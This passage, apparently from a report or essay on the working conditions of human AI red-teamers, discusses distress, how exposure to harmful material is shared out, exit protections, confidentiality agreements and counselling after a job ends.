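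One project in that study supported its test users better. The team, which was developing an AI therapy product, arranged for a human counsellor to follow up with users who showed signs of distress, because it felt responsible for the people helping it. The same reasoning applies to paid red-teamers.

Organisers also have to watch who gets the worst material. An interviewee said that in one Chinese team, men who disliked testing for pornography moved to other work or left, and managers replaced them with women, whom they considered less likely to quit. This is one person's account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. But the worst material could also fall to a few people in a multilingual pool. If only one tester speaks Burmese, that person will get every violent or sexual test in Burmese unless the organiser recruits a second speaker or limits the hours.

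The researchers say the PLACES students could leave at any time without consequences. This protection is important but may have been hard to use, because the supervisors were university staff and a student might hesitate to disappoint a lecturer. Students paid per prompt also lost income as soon as they stopped. An organiser could make leaving easier by paying for hours already worked, letting people switch topics without giving a reason, and providing a contact outside the university.

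Testers face an added risk of distress when the stereotypes they test are about themselves, as happened with the Korean students. Organisers who recruit people for their experience of prejudice should warn them of this risk before they agree to take part, and offer them other subjects to test.

Confidentiality can make recovery harder. Gillespie and colleagues consider support from coworkers, friends and family one of the most effective protections, but a red-teamer who has signed a broad non-disclosure agreement may be afraid to seek it. The agreement should state plainly that red-teamers may discuss their health and working conditions with a doctor, a union or their family, as long as they leave out the technical details.

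The organiser should also pay for counselling for some months after the job ends. Moderators have reported symptoms long after they stopped working, so a red-teamer on a two-week contract could finish before symptoms appear. Many contractors have no health benefits through the company whose model they test.
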